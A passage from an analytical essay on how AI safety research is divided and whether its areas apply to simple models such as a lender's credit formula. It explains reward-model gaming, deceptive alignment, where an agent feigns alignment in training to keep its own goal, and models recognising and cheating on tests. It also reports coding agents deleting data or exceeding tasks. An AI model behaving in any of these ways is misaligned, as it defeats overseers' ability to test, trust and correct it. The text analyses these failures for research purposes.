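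Hendrycks and Mazeika also group "a large share" of safety research differently, into AI security, which helps models cope with adversaries; transparency, which helps people understand models; and machine ethics, which aims to create artificial agents that behave ethically. A recession that spoils the lender's estimates fits easily under robustness in the four-area division, but it has no obvious place in the three-part grouping because no adversary caused it.

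### One failure in different divisions

Suppose a developer wants a language model to give advice that people find useful. People cannot rate every answer, so they rate a sample, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The language model then trains to get high predicted ratings. For an answer $y$, the predicted rating is

$$\hat r(y) = r(y) + e(y)$$

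where $r(y)$ is the rating that people would give and $e(y)$ is the reward model's error. The errors may be small for the answers in the sample. But training searches for answers with a high $\hat r(y)$, and a large positive error raises the score just as well as good advice does. Imagine three answers that people would rate 7, 6 and 3, while the reward model gives them 7.1, 5.8 and 9.4. Training will favour the third answer, which is the worst.

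Hendrycks and colleagues classify this kind of failure as proxy gaming, which they place under alignment, but they write that advances in robustness and monitoring are "key to mitigating proxy gaming". They argue that if a neural network defines the objective, another system that maximises it will tend to find the network's errors, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. They therefore want researchers to make learned reward functions robust to such a search and test them regularly for loopholes. Monitoring could help catch a model that wins approval by deceiving people, and help an operator decide when to stop it.

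The failure belongs to two areas because it involves two models. The language model has a bad objective, and the reward model receives unusual inputs that training has in effect selected for scoring higher than they should. Hendrycks and his co-author define alignment by hazards that arise when a model pursues the wrong goals, and robustness by vulnerability to hazards from sources other than the model. Under these definitions, the failure is an alignment problem if "the model" means the language model and a robustness problem if it means the reward model.

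Even proxy gaming detection is hard to place. The course covered it under monitoring, but the engineer asked in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* whether a detector would just measure how well the programmer had specified the goal. Woodside answered that developers may have a slow measure, such as asking a large group of people, and a quick one, such as a reward model. A detector that could identify when the two diverged, without asking the people each time, "could help a lot". In the example, it would flag the answer with a score of 9.4 before anyone had rated it. The engineer was right that the detector measures a fault in the specification, but developers can use that measurement while the system is running.

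The table shows where the exploited score falls in each division. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the case themselves, and the classifications in the other rows come from applying each division's definitions.

| Division | Most natural place | Other possible place |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Reward hacking | Scalable oversight, since people can rate only some answers |
| DeepMind, 2018, and CSET, 2021 | Specification | Robustness, if the system in question is the reward model |
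| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Robustness and monitoring, which supply remedies |
| Mohseni and colleagues, 2021 | Performance and robustness, applied to the reward model | Run-time error detection, for errors that remain |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | Development | Control, if the developer discovers the fault in use |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misalignment, if the system knows that the developer would object | Mistakes, if it does not know |
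| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malfunctions | None, as the heading covers most technical faults |

In the 2025 Google DeepMind row, the failure's classification depends on what the language model knows, which may be difficult to find out. The developer can compare predicted ratings with real ones without knowing this. For this failure, a division by fault or remedy is therefore more useful to the developer than one based on the language model's knowledge.

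### Safety and security

The exploited score resembles an attack, though nobody intended one. This makes it hard to classify under *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which separates the two fields by intent. The paper defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks and preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

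The argument for separating accidental threats from deliberate ones is that they need different tools. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, a sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker can get past this check by changing the message and computing a new checksum to match. To detect such tampering, the sender and receiver need a secret key, which lets them compute an authentication code that the attacker cannot reproduce.

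The lender faces the same choice of tools. If the applicant with two missed payments owes 40% of a year's income but enters 20%, the estimated risk falls from about 35% to 25%, whether the wrong figure is a mistake or a lie. Intent therefore matters here mainly for choosing a safeguard outside the model. Asking people to enter the figure twice would catch many typing errors, but to catch a lie the lender needs bank statements.

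The border that Lin and colleagues propose cuts across the four areas. Robustness covers attacks as well as accidents, monitoring covers planted backdoors as well as emergent abilities, and systemic safety includes cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers count adversarial robustness as a safety problem while others keep the fields apart, and that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report includes malicious use within safety.

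Security problems can also lead to safety problems, and the reverse. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car may make it crash, and someone spreading disinformation may exploit a bias that developers left in a model by accident. Lin and colleagues add that the remedies can conflict, because openness about how a model works helps people find its faults but may also help attackers.

The engineer who reviewed the course wondered whether protecting machine learning systems from hijackers was part of ML safety. Woodside replied that people could steal a responsible developer's models and use them irresponsibly. The theft would be a security failure, but the resulting danger may be one that the developer's safety work was meant to prevent.

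The exploited reward score is a case where intent is a poor guide to choosing tools. Nobody attacks the reward model, so the failure concerns safety by Lin and colleagues' definition. But in their message example, an attacker differs from noise not only in malice but also in adapting to the checksum. Training adapts too, so a test suited to random errors could miss the answers that training finds, and the developer may need methods from security research even without an attacker.

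### What a division is for

A division of research might help people decide what to work on without covering every risk or keeping its parts separate. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list of problems "non-exhaustive" and the problems "interconnected and interdependent". Anomaly detection, for instance, can help reveal proxy gaming and suspicious network activity, and can trigger a fail-safe when something unexpected happens. They also argue that success in one area is not enough, because a system with a good objective may still behave wrongly in a rare event or run on software that an attacker has compromised.

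The overlaps matter little when the division is used to guide work. A developer who sees a problem labelled "proxy gaming" knows to examine the objective, and the recommended remedies draw on robustness and monitoring. The overlaps cause more trouble when someone has to count research or fund it. For example, a funder that supported only "alignment" might reject a project to test reward models for loopholes because it looked like robustness research. Lin and colleagues make a related argument for clearly distinguishing safety from security, which they think would help funding agencies allocate money and policymakers write suitable rules.

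How well an area of safety research fits a simple model can depend on which year's borders are used. The lender's formula can be badly calibrated, but it cannot lie. Under the 2021 borders, monitoring included honesty, so part of it did not apply to the formula. Once honesty moved to alignment, monitoring fitted the formula better and alignment fitted it worse. It is safer to ask about calibration and honesty separately than to ask whether monitoring or alignment applies.

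## The view that the areas apply to every learned model

The broadest view is that the areas of safety research cover the lender's four-number formula for the same reasons they cover a chatbot. The arguments for this view are based on how models learn, what safety research is for, and what researchers have published under that name.

### Fitting a function to data

Every learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to data, and the simplest example is a straight line. Suppose a student hangs weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 newtons from a spring, which stretches by 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres. Linear regression picks the line $f$ with the smallest residual sum of squares,

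$$\mathrm{RSS} = \sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a weight, $y_i$ is the stretch that the student measured and $f(x_i)$ is the stretch that the line predicts. The line $f(x)=2x$ passes through all four points, so its RSS is zero. For a weight of 10 newtons it predicts 20 centimetres.

Now take a different function:

$$g(x) = 2x + c\,(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)$$

The added term is zero at each of the four weights, so $g$ fits the measurements perfectly for any $c$. At 10 newtons, it predicts a stretch of about 50 centimetres with $c=0.01$ and about 5 centimetres with $c=-0.005$. Predictions between the measured points are also unreliable. With $c=4$, the prediction for 2.5 newtons rises from 5 centimetres to 7.25.

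The same construction works for any fitted function and any finite set of measurements. If a loss depends only on the predictions at the measured points, it is the same for $f$ and $g$, so training cannot distinguish them. More measurements rule out some alternatives but always leave infinitely many.

To choose between these functions, the student needs knowledge of springs that the four measurements do not contain. Under Hooke's law, for example, a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it within the spring's elastic range. A student who knows this can trust the line up to that limit. Weaker knowledge may also be enough. If the student knows only that the relationship must take one of two forms, the data may rule one out.

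The lender is in the same position. Suppose no past borrower owed more than a year's income, and the applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job now owes three years' income. The logistic regression gives $z=5.9$, a default risk of 99.7%. The decision tree puts the applicant in the same leaf as before, where 45 in 100 defaulted, because its only split on debt is at 35% of income. Both models may fit the past records well, but the lender can't tell from those records which is right about this applicant.

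Compared with a straight line, a neural network has a different loss and vastly more possible inputs. An image of a million pixels, with 8 bits for each, can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ values, and training can cover only a tiny part of them. The argument also extends to alignment. A system that pursues the goal its developers intended and a system that pursues a different goal could happen to act identically throughout training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. At least part of the alignment problem is therefore a problem of extrapolation, which a straight line has too.

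This argument shows that every learned model can fail in one important way, but it may be too general to be useful. Newtonian mechanics fitted the observations for more than a century and then failed far outside their range, so the argument applies to physics as much as to machine learning. It is close to the problem of induction, the philosophical question of how past observations can justify conclusions about unobserved cases. And if someone fits a straight line to a curve, the error comes from choosing the wrong kind of function, and it helps little to call it distribution shift or deception.

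The argument also obscures a difference between the line and the network. The student knows exactly what the line predicts at 10 newtons and is unsure only about the spring. The developers of a large network may be unsure about both the world and what their model will do in it. They also have no equivalent of Hooke's law from which to judge how far good behaviour in training will continue beyond it.

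### Safety as the reduction of harm

A second argument starts from the purpose of the research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many safety researchers would agree if asked, but find that the field often works with a narrower idea, as in the emphasis Hendrycks and colleagues put on long-term and long-tail risks. Research on biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy clearly aims to reduce harm, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal to safety or outside it.

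Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and set two tests. First, the concept should explain why the field's typical research programmes belong together, since it is not obvious what a philosophical argument about whether agents have reasons to seek power has in common with technical work on anomaly detection. Second, it should help to reduce the harm that AI systems do. A definition can do this indirectly, because it affects which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

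They mainly criticize what they call the Catastrophic Conception, which restricts the field to catastrophes from future systems. They argue that it fails the test of explanation because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Adversarial robustness and interpretability, for example, have no deep connection to catastrophe. The restriction also separates harms with the same cause. The text a language model trained on can lead it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs.

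Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the restriction also does badly on the practical test, because it pushes aside work on present harms however much good that work would do. Experiments are also easier to run and assess on existing systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, such experiments count as safety research only if somebody argues that the results will carry over to future systems, so two teams could do much the same experiments and only one of them be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that developers could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

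For similar reasons, they reject defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work and many governance proposals.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue about kinds of harm and kinds of method, so applying their conclusion to simple models is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A minimum size for models, like a minimum severity for harms, would exclude projects before anyone had asked how much harm they could prevent. For example, a check that stopped the lender's web form from entering zero years of work for self-employed people might spare many applicants a wrongful refusal. The inference requires that the lender's software count as an AI system, which depends on whose definition one uses.

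Even then, the view would not follow, because research on the lender's formula could belong to the field without all four areas being useful to it. The research could also deserve little money, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini want projects to compete for funding on how much harm they are likely to prevent.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical test is also easier for the Safety Conception to pass than it looks. They compare imagined research communities, and the one that follows the Safety Conception chooses projects by how much it expects them to reduce harm. That community will do well almost by definition if its members can estimate this. If they can't, a narrower community that understands a few problems thoroughly might prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a broad field would give catastrophic risks less attention, and reply that work on those risks would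 still come first if it had more merit. This reply again assumes that people can compare the merits of different projects.

### What researchers have published

The third argument is based on practice rather than definitions. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research to see whether AI safety was as concerned with existential risk as public discussion suggested. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" or "remove". This gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers.

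They then read titles and abstracts, and finally full texts. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or that were too specific to one application. The 383 papers that remained addressed eight types of risk:

| Type of risk | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Wrong labels in the training data, corrupted inputs |
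| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Models that nobody can inspect, violations of privacy |
| System misspecification | 66 | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Goals that differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Agents that break constraints as they learn |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Altered inputs, poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Data that change over time |
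| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Agents that tamper with their own rewards |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address more than one type. Unsafe exploration and undesirable behaviour mostly concern agents, and together they account for only 74 of the 475. Most of the other types could affect a model that only classifies. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that very few deal explicitly with human extinction.

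Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms tend to occur together in the titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. Three of them concern people and society, reinforcement learning, and adversarial attacks on deep networks. The fourth concerns supervised learning, and its methods include random forests and support vector machines as well as neural networks. (A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.) Papers in this cluster concentrate on accuracy, generalisation, and robustness to noise and outliers. The map also contains the terms "logistic regression" and "regression tree". This is good evidence that simple models appear in published safety research, though an abstract may mention a method only because the researchers used it for comparison.

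The review is a weaker guide to how much of safety research concerns such models. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if a few bad data points do not upset it, even outside AI safety, so a search for words beginning with "robust" favours the type of risk that ranked first. The reviewers required papers to have a safety motive, which probably removed many of the purely statistical ones, but they had to judge what counted as such a motive. Their rule against papers on a single application may have had the opposite effect to the search term, since it would probably exclude a study of one bank's credit model.

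Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites central to parts of the field, and included few preprints. The Alignment Forum exists mainly because of concern about powerful misaligned AI, so including it would probably have raised the share of work on agents. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the research on large language models had gone through peer review.

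Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later extended their collection in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They compared 1,780 safety papers dating up to 9 July 2025, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, with 1,775 papers from two conferences on AI ethics. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", meaning that these did little to engage with the other field or to combine its concerns with their own. Of the disengaged papers, 12.27% dealt with noise and outliers. The topic was therefore still present in the larger collection, but because this figure covers both safety and ethics papers, it does not show whether the topic's share of safety research had changed.

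In the later study, concern about people who have no recourse against an automated decision appeared almost only in the ethics papers, which counts against the argument from practice. Someone whom the lender wrongly refuses has this problem. Researchers do publish work on simple models as safety research, but they have mostly studied this typical harm of such models as ethics.

### Whether so broad a category can guide research

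A category that includes both a fitted line and an autonomous agent may be too broad to help anyone decide what to work on. In safety science, "safety" usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that in AI the word has already spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Its examples include biased decisions on loan applications.

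Fearnley and Habli connect this expansion with growing conflict inside the field. They quote John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at the University of Oxford, complaining that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They do not conclude that the expansion is good or bad overall.

Their history weakens the broad view less than it first seems to, because it describes an expansion in the kinds of harm. They attribute this expansion largely to AI systems becoming more complex, adaptable and widespread. Safety science developed around older systems that followed fixed rules and were fairly easy to understand, and in those respects the lender's formula is more like them than a chatbot is. Including simple models therefore need not stretch the concept.

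Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the charge that their definition of AI safety is so broad that it is trivial. The definition excludes research on whether those with power over AI hold it legitimately, and on how technology could make new forms of political representation possible. It can also exclude work on explaining a decision to the person it harmed, if the aim is to help that person understand or challenge the decision rather than to prevent future harm. So some research on the lender's refusals would fall outside AI safety because of its aim, whatever the size of the model.

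A definition with limits may still not help developers decide what to do next, but Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning of safety does. In industries such as transport and energy, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. When "safety" can refer to many harms, the developers have to specify which ones they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The lender's safety case might cover wrongful refusals and stale records, while the case for an agent that shops online would have to cover unwanted purchases. Each case would lead to definite work, and noting that both systems are functions fitted to data would add little to either.

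Kasirzadeh similarly argues that legislators can address specific, observable failures without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. One of her proposals would require adversarial testing, published information about the model and secure handling of data for any AI system used where safety or people's rights are at stake. This requirement depends on how the system is used, so it could well cover the lender's formula, if that counts as an AI system. Testing the formula might take an afternoon, since it has only three inputs to vary.

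## The view that large and general models are a different problem

Tests can cover most of what the lender's formula does, but not most of what a model does if it accepts any request a person can type. On the narrower view of safety research, this makes such a model a different problem. The areas may apply loosely to a logistic regression, but the most important research is about failures that a logistic regression cannot have.

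### When greater capability reduces safety

In their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety research broadly, as research aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial. They focused on cases where greater capability is likely to reduce safety, and on problems likely to get harder during the 2020s. Most faults of the lender's formula don't fit the first category, since a more accurate formula would misjudge fewer applicants. Some may fit the second. Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted more extreme events as systems become more closely connected, which could affect simple trading programs too.

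Hendrycks gave an example of the first group in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers. When the reward was average speed, a small model did what its designers wanted, but a larger one gamed the measure. The 2021 paper also mentions language models that produced more misconceptions as they grew. A developer who assumes that better models are safer would miss both problems.

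Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus with engineering history. Safety methods developed for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, so the researchers expect software methods not to carry over to machine learning. The narrower view adds another division within machine learning, between models whose limits are obvious, such as the digit reader and the lender's formula, and models that surprise their makers. After the release of one model that handles images and text, users discovered that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine" (a program for making video games) to a request markedly improved the pictures.

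### Abilities that nobody specified

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, stress that emergent abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, which lack them. One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. In the GPT-3 family, scores stayed close to zero until models had 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, scores improved at 68 billion.

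Even a model's developers can misjudge what a larger model will be able to do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the chance $p$ that a model gets one digit right rises smoothly with its number of parameters $N$. If the answer has $L$ digits and only a perfect answer earns credit, then

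$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so that $p$ approaches 1 as the model grows. The second formula treats the digits as independent, which is only roughly true. The expected number of wrong digits is about $L(1-p)$. For a five-digit answer, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer | Expected wrong digits |
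|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 23.7% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 0.25 |

The step from 25% to 50% barely changes the share of perfect answers, while the step from 75% to 95% adds 54 percentage points. The number of wrong digits falls steadily. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gives a perfect answer once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 problems and appear unable to add.

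Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family. The jump in arithmetic disappeared when they rescored the same outputs by the number of errors. With more test problems, every model did better than chance even when only perfect answers counted. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests with 39 preferred scoring methods, and found that two of these methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They then deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability in image networks with a single hidden layer by choosing a sharp scoring rule. A sudden jump on a graph is therefore poor evidence that large language models are special.

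But their explanation may not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already considered all-or-nothing scoring and thought it incomplete as an explanation, since jumps also appear on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two collections of multiple-choice questions at different points in training. Accuracy improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain level, and so did two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

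Work from 2025 and 2026 has left the dispute open. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the right score also depends on what it means to master a task. If a clerk gets four of the five digits in a repayment right, the bill is still wrong. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the literature and conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others. For example, otherwise similar models trained from different random numbers can split into a group that has an ability and a group that lacks it. They prefer to ask whether a mechanism inside the network explains an ability, and report that researchers have not yet checked this for most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats whether abilities appear suddenly as contested.

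The comparison with simple models depends little on who is right. Even if abilities grow smoothly, developers can forecast only the ones they already measure. To plot progress in addition, for example, they first need a set of addition problems. The Unreal Engine trick surprised people because nobody had been testing for it. By contrast, if the lender fitted its formula again with ten times as many records, the output would still be a chance of default.

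### Pursuing a goal over many steps

Large models can also be parts of agents, which take a series of actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is good for from what it pursues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is good for keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The lender's formula is not one either, because the fitting program did all the searching and the finished formula only does arithmetic.

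Training could also produce a network that does its own searching, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits beneath the training process. Developers choose the training objective but do not directly choose the network's own objective. For example, an agent might learn to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so in a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent might navigate skilfully to the furniture.

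Under distribution shift, an agent like the one in the maze may remain competent while pursuing the wrong goal. The lender does not face this problem, because its formula can only return a bad number. Hendrycks and colleagues call the agent's kind of failure a "competent error". Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to buy a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Hendrycks and Mazeika add the more speculative concern that agents with many goals have a reason to acquire power, because power helps with most goals.

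It is uncertain how far present models contain optimisers. In his talk, Hendrycks mentioned research that had found something like an optimiser inside transformers, the networks behind large language models, when they learn from examples in a prompt. But fitting a few examples is still far from planning to reach a goal in the world.

Agents have caused trouble in practice, whatever is going on inside them. By 2026, public collections of people's sessions with coding agents included cases where an agent took unauthorised actions, went beyond its task or deleted data. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used some of these cases in *EvalDetectBench*, a study of how well models recognise tests. They also cite 2026 reports of models that cheated in tests by exploiting the knowledge that they were being tested. One report concerns Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on a benchmark for agents that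 browse the web.

These incidents were possible because the agents could choose their next action. A script attached to the lender's formula could delete the lender's records only if a programmer had written the deletion into it. The incidents do not show that any agent had a hidden objective, since a vague instruction or an ordinary mistake can also lead to a deleted file.

### Recognising a test

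Testers usually assume that a model will behave in use much as it did in the test. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this assumption can fail, which they call deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective performs well in training because training would otherwise change that objective.

In their toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many of five runs as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first and second runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can reach B in the remaining three. The agent therefore reaches B more often if it first behaves in a way that looks perfectly aligned.

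Hubinger and colleagues propose that deceptive alignment requires a mesa-optimiser that meets three conditions:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, so that it covers what happens after training has next adjusted the model.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some model of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point, because training stops or because of something it does itself.

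An agent whose objective covers only the present run gains nothing by protecting that objective from later changes. An agent that cannot model the selection process has no reason to give up reaching B now. And if the threat of being changed will never end, good behaviour in training gives the agent no later opportunity to reach B.

The lender's logistic regression cannot meet any of these conditions. It is not an optimiser, so it has no objective that could extend across updates. Its loss function is part of the fitting program, and the finished formula cannot represent that function or the selection process. The formula computes only one applicant's chance of default, so it cannot form expectations about its own future. Even if the lender added an input showing whether training was still under way, the formula could only multiply that input by a weight. These limits follow from the equation,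 so they hold however well the lender fits it.

A simple system can still behave differently under test without deceiving anyone. Suppose the formula had another input for the branch where a person applied, and every test record came from the same branch. The test could then be misleading about how the formula behaves at other branches. But the lender could find the weight for that input and remove it. If the test records are copies of real applications, the four-number formula must treat them exactly as it treats the originals.

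Developers of large language models have no such guarantee. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. They chose up to five questions for each model, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

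The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use, 11.25% of the variation in scores came from which model had produced the transcript. Their examples of real use also came from public sources, which probably differ from any company's traffic. But neither problem makes it likely that all twelve models were guessing.

Li and colleagues also did not measure whether models that recognise a test when asked act on that recognition. Some of the work they review comes closer to doing so. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Several research teams, including Anthropic's, then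 altered the internal activity linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Of the three findings, this is the best evidence that recognition can affect a test's result, because the researchers intervened instead of just observing.

A model's ability to tell a test from real use is well short of evidence for deceptive alignment. It may be part of what the second condition requires, but it does little to show that the model has an objective of its own, let alone one that extends across updates. It is still a problem for developers, because good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence about behaviour in use, even if the model has no plan.

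### Size, generality and agency

One objection is that none of these differences depends directly on size. The lender's forest of a thousand trees is very large, yet it has no unplanned abilities, takes no actions and cannot recognise an evaluation. Very small systems, however, can avoid detection. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simple digital organisms that evolved to detect when they were being monitored and "play dead" until the monitoring ended. Unlike the lender's formula, those organisms reproduced under selection, but they were far simpler than a large language model.

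Research on emergent abilities also suggests that parameter count matters less than its graphs imply. Wei and colleagues warn that no single measure captures scale and that better data may allow an ability to appear in a smaller model. On a broad test of subjects such as law and history, the language model Gopher clearly beat chance only at 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla did so with 70 billion and a similar amount of training compute. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at around 100 billion parameters, but another soon got the same behaviour from much smaller models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt reorganisation even in small models, based on several continuous measures, which make a scoring artefact less likely.

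Defenders of the narrower view can reply that models have usually become more general by becoming larger. The abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue appeared first in the larger models of each family, and in one of the studies that Li and colleagues review, evaluation awareness increased predictably with scale in four families of open models. Size is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look for these failures, but a less good definition of where they can occur. This matters for small language models and for laws that use thresholds of training compute.

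The view is more convincing if it is about generality and agency, but a system can have one without the other. A chatbot without tools is general and can surprise its developers with a new ability, but it can only produce text. The boat-racing agent could only play one game, but it pursued a high score over many steps. It could do this without recognising a test or acquiring an unplanned skill. Research on unplanned abilities would therefore do little for the boat-racing agent, while research on badly chosen objectives could help with both systems.

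## The view that safety belongs to the deployed system, not the model

The lender could use its formula to refuse loans or to decide whom to offer free debt advice. If the formula wrongly gives someone a 35% risk of default, that person may lose the chance to buy a house in the first case and receive an unnecessary letter in the second. Because the same error can have such different effects, many safety engineers would say that sorting problems by the kind of model, whether small or large, misidentifies the cause of harm. They would start with how people use the model.

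### Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, explains the idea with a valve. An engineer can examine a valve and estimate its reliability, which is the probability that it will keep meeting its specification under given conditions. But it is meaningless to call the valve safe without knowing the plant around it, since a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls safety an emergent property because it arises from the way parts interact. (The emergent abilities of language models are different, since they belong to a single model.)

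One of her examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. One day, the catalyst was already in the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped.

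Leveson's alternative to blaming a faulty component is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system has to stay within certain constraints, such as having enough cooling water whenever the catalyst is present. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on the system and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the system's current state. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce the constraints, for instance because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong. Controllers also have controllers above them, as when managers supervise operators, regulators supervise companies, and legislatures set the rules for regulators.

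The lender's software is a controller that represents each applicant with three numbers. If the web form records zero years of work for a self-employed person, that representation is wrong. The feedback is also incomplete, because the lender learns which borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could refit the formula on new records every year and still not detect its wrongful refusals. An appeals process would supply some of the missing information, but replacing the formula with a large neural network would not.

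STAMP also casts doubt on the idea that an accident has one cause that researchers can categorize. In 1995 the pilot of an airliner approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven ways to explain the mistake, including a pilot in a hurry, a chart that labelled Rozo as R, poor training by the airline and the lack of a worldwide standard. Each is a complete explanation by itself, so the "root cause" depends on where investigators stop looking. If their only categories are for faults in a model, they will probably stop at the model.

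In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes. The first is the event itself, such as an explosion. The second is the conditions that led to the event, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal. The third is the reasons those conditions existed, such as complacency, pressure to produce or poor maintenance procedures. She expects work on the third level to do the most good, because the same weaknesses contribute to many different accidents. She also writes that software usually leads to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

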